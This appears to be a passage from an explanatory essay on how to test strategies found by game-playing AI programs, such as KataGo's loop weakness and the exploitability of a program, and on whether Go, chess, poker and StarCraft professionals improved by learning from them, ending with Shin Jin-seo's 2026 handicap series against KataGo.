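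A rollout gives actual results instead of an estimate. If a move wins a share *p* of *n* games, the margin of error is about

*1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)*

With *p* near 50%, 10,000 games give a margin of error of about one percentage point. But as with TD-Gammon's rollouts, the result can mislead if the program plays the position badly. If KataGo plays both sides and fails to detect on either side that a loop is in danger, the result will be wrong despite the small margin of error. The games also measure only how well the move works between those players, and people might get a different result.

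An independently trained program, like the one that rated Move 37 as good, can catch errors that only the first program makes. But programs trained in similar ways can have the same weaknesses. Wang and colleagues' adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two strong programs it had never played before. People later used loops to beat both of them and two other Go programs. In a position with a loop, a beginner's opinion would have been more useful than a second superhuman program's.

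A more demanding test is to train an opponent to punish the strategy. A program's exploitability is how much the best possible opponent gains against it, compared with perfect play on both sides. If perfect players would each win half the time, an opponent that wins 97% of games shows an exploitability of at least 47 percentage points, since a better opponent might exist.

Failing to find an adversary that beats a program is weak evidence that none exists. One of Tseng and colleagues' adversaries won only 4% of games at 4,096 simulations against the version of KataGo that had trained for nine rounds, but another won 59% under the same conditions. The original loop adversary also made little progress for a long time before it suddenly found a strategy that worked against deep search.

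A series of such tests can still show whether training is helping. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) describes Solly, a program that learned the bluffing game Liar's Poker through self-play. In a small three-player version, opponents trained to exploit Solly did well against an early version of the program and progressively worse against later ones. Self-play had therefore removed some of Solly's weaknesses, or at least made them harder for that kind of opponent to find.

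Training opponents takes a lot of computation. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a faster method that searches directly for situations where a program fails. Either approach may find a weakness unrelated to the move in question. To test one move, every game should start from the position just after it.

The last test is to replay the strategy under human limits, as DeepMind did with the delayed Quake agents. A strategy may fail this test and still be right for a program without those limits. Even a strategy that passes may be useful against only a few opponents. Pelrine could carry out the loop attack by hand, but it works only against players who miss a danger that most beginners would see.

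## 2016 to 2026: what human players copied and what they could not

If human players copy a machine's strategy and play better, they had lacked the knowledge to play that way before. Backgammon players, for example, could have stopped slotting long before rollouts persuaded them to. If players understand a strategy but still cannot make it work, they probably lack the necessary speed, memory or precision.

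This test can mislead. Players may copy a move only because a famous program played it. They may copy only part of a plan, as could happen with the early 3-3 invasion in Go, and wrongly conclude that the plan doesn't work. Or they may reject a strategy they could use because they dislike the risk, as Zijlstra did with Diplodocus's German opening.

Opponents also adapt. Suppose a new opening wins 56% of games while it is unfamiliar and 52% once opponents have learned to answer it. Its advantage over an even score has fallen from six points to two, so two thirds of the early advantage came from surprise. If everyone adopts the opening, its users win 50% of their games again because they are playing each other, even though they all play better than before. Their win rate no longer shows the improvement, so measuring it takes a judge from outside the game.

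### Seventy-one years of Go moves

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, used KataGo as the judge. They examined the first 60 moves of professional games from 1950 to 2021, more than 5.8 million moves in all. For each one, KataGo chose its own move in the same position and estimated the chance of winning after both. The quality of the human move was

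*100% − (chance of winning after KataGo's move − chance of winning after the human's move)*

If KataGo's move would win 55% of the time and the professional's 52%, the professional's move scores 97%.

The quality of human Go play changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016 and other strong programs appeared in 2017. The rise remained after researchers allowed for differences between individual players, so stronger players replacing weaker ones does not fully explain it.

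They also measured novelty by finding the first move in each game that departed from every earlier game in the database. The score was 60 minus the number of that move, so a game that departed at move 10 scored 50 and one that departed at move 15 scored 45. This score tends to fall over time, because each new game adds to the known sequences. It jumped after 2016, which means professionals were leaving known sequences earlier.

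The new moves also improved more than the others. The table shows average quality in percentage points, compared with other moves before 2016:

| | Before superhuman programs | After |
|---|---|---|
| First new move of a game | −0.61 | +0.50 |
| Other moves | 0 | +0.60 |

A professional who left known sequences used to lose about 0.6 points more than with another move. Afterwards the difference was only about 0.1.

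An improvement of 0.6 percentage points per move would add up to roughly 18 percentage points over the first 60 moves against an opponent who had not improved, since each player makes 30 of those moves. The effect on real results would be smaller, because KataGo's estimates assume strong play for the rest of the game and people make mistakes.

Shin and colleagues suggest that programs encouraged players to try new moves, and that this improved the players' decisions. Their figures only weakly support the second claim. Each game has just one "first new move", so these moves account for only about 3% of the average improvement. The moves that follow are usually played in unfamiliar positions too, but the calculation groups them with the familiar ones. New ideas may therefore have contributed much more than 3%, but this comparison cannot show how much.

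### Did professionals just memorise the answers?

If professionals had only memorised KataGo's top moves, the rest of their moves should not have improved. About 40% of human moves matched KataGo's top choice. When Shin and colleagues removed these, the remaining 60% showed a similar rise in quality. This test does not rule out memorisation, because a player could have memorised KataGo's second choice or a different program's top move.

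Memorisation is a less likely explanation for two other results. The quality of moves 21 to 50 rose, even though 99% of games had left all known sequences by move 21, so players could rarely have memorised the right answers. Quality also rose for replies made just after an opponent departed from KataGo's recommended moves, where a memorised sequence would have ended.

The researchers then checked whether players had copied the new moves from programs. They added 600,000 moves from games between programs to their database, as if those games had been played just before 2016, so that a human move copied from one of them would no longer count as new. The rise in novelty hardly changed, but the added moves cover only a small part of what professionals might have seen while training.

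KataGo's scores may also overstate how much players have improved, because people who train with a program may learn to choose the moves it rates highly even where its ratings are wrong. KataGo's misjudgment of loops of stones is an extreme example, but loops are rare in professional games, so this error is unlikely to explain an improvement across millions of opening moves.

Professionals can also use moves that they do not fully understand. *AI is rewiring how the world's best Go players think* (towforce, 2026) quotes an MIT Technology Review article in which one leading player says AI seems to think "in a higher dimension". *AI and intelligence* (Fanatical Futurist, 2026) reports that players now train to reproduce AI moves as closely as they can, even when they do not understand the reasons for them. It also reports that programs have given more people access to good training, and that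 more women are rising through the ranks as a result.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

The Go study compares periods, so it cannot show which lesson improved a player's moves. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut and colleagues tried to teach specific concepts they had extracted from AlphaZero. The four grandmasters first solved chess puzzles that illustrated the concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to further puzzles, and finally tried new ones based on the same concepts.

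All four players did better at the end than at the beginning. If each had been equally likely to improve or get worse, all four would have improved by chance one time in 16, so the result is encouraging but far from conclusive. Practice may also have helped. A comparison group that solved the same puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's answers would have shown how much of the improvement came from practice.

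An answer in this experiment was correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, so the grandmasters may have learned to predict AlphaZero's moves without becoming stronger players. Puzzle solvers also know there is something to find, while tournament players have to notice the opportunity unprompted. Still, the experiment suggests that people can learn at least some of AlphaZero's unfamiliar ideas, and that a few examples can be enough.

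### Overbets spread, but what about Stalkers?

Poker professionals seem to have learned a lot from Libratus. In the interview that Dharna and colleagues reproduce, Brown recalled Libratus's opponents saying that overbets were one of the main things they would use more often. He said that overbets had since become much more popular in high-stakes games, and that professionals now routinely train with programs.

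The claim that professionals learned overbets from the match comes from one of Libratus's creators, who gives no figures. They could have learned them from training programs instead. Either way, players had always been able to make huge bets but had lacked the knowledge to use them well. They could still copy only part of Libratus's strategy, because its mixture of bet sizes is too complicated for people to reproduce.

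AlphaStar's two best-known habits are building extra workers and massing Stalkers against Immortals. The first takes no special skill, so StarCraft professionals could have adopted it quickly if it was a good idea. The second depends on very fast control, so it should have spread much less, however well players understood it.

There is little evidence to check this prediction. MaNa tried the extra workers himself in January 2019, but that was only one game. Soon after the matches, Irpan thought that extra workers were reasonable and that massed Stalkers might need superhuman control. He also pointed out that neither strategy was entirely new, since players had massed workers before and Stalkers had always been a core Protoss unit. A later increase in either would therefore not prove that people had copied AlphaStar.

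Recorded games could answer part of the question. Researchers could compare games from before and after January 2019, counting the workers professionals had when they started their second base and the Stalkers they had when the opponent had Immortals. They would have to separate AlphaStar's influence from the effects of Blizzard's patches and new maps. Even if professionals clearly did not copy AlphaStar's use of Stalkers, that would not prove the units were too hard to control, because professionals might have found a better plan.

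### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat KataGo by two games to one. He was the first professional to win an official series against it. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*, published that September, wrongly calls him the first human to defeat KataGo. The amateur Kellin Pelrine had already beaten it with the loop attack.

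He also had a large handicap. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a report in the Guangzhou newspaper Yangcheng Evening News, describes the conditions:

- Shin started each game with two extra stones on the board, worth about 17 points.
- He had five hours per game, followed by 30 seconds per move.
- KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate while Shin was thinking.

Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) explains that the organisers chose the handicap and the time limits to give both sides a roughly equal chance. In 2017 Ke Jie, then the world's top player, lost 3–0 to AlphaGo without a handicap.

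Shin lost the first game badly on 17 July. Two days later he chose a long, standard corner sequence that filled much of the board early and left KataGo less room to catch up. He then tried to avoid fights. KataGo attacked in the middle of the game, and Shin said afterwards that at one point he thought he was losing. He won by 4.5 points after nearly five hours.

Shin won the deciding game on 21 July by 11.5 points. The Hong Kong Economic Journal (信報) report *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026) describes a quiet contest for territory with no major fighting. These accounts describe ordinary Go, with no sign of the loop attack. Because Shin had a lead of about 17 points, he could win by staying ahead, without finding a flaw in KataGo.

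### When copying the machine is a mistake

Shin was an unlikely player to win by departing from KataGo's style. Live in the Future's *The World’s Most AI-Like Go Player Just Beat AI*, a blog post about the series, cites a 2022 study in which 37.5% of his moves matched KataGo's first choice, compared with an average of 28.5% for professionals. It also quotes him saying that copying AI moves had led to heavy fighting and easy losses, and that the series taught him to build the board in his own style.

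The blog explains his success by arguing that a weaker player should make the game as predictable as possible. That is good advice only for a player who already has a lead. Suppose Shin loses an average of 12 points to KataGo in a quiet game and 18 in a game full of fights, but the results of fights vary much more. With standard deviations of 8 and 20 points, his chances of winning would be:

| | Quiet game | Game full of fights |
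|---|---|---|
| No handicap | 7% | 18% |
| 17-point handicap | 73% | 48% |

Without a handicap, Shin should fight because he would need something unusual to happen, but with a 17-point advantage he should play quietly. The figures are invented, but they show how the same player can need opposite strategies against the same opponent.

Fighting a program also puts a person at a practical disadvantage. The Yangcheng Evening News report points out that when an AI starts a fight or leaves a threatened group alone, its opponent can be almost certain that it has an answer ready. A person who copies such a move may not have one, because the move's value depends on continuations that KataGo has examined and the person has not.

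The series is weaker evidence of human progress than its result suggests. A 2–1 win is statistically compatible with anything from about a 9% to a 99% chance of winning each game. There is also no earlier series to compare it with. Measuring progress would have required a leading player from before 2016 to face the same version of KataGo with the same handicap. Shin and colleagues' research comes closer to measuring progress because it uses the same program to judge old and new professional moves. It shows that professionals' opening play has improved, but not that they are catching up with the programs, which have also become stronger.
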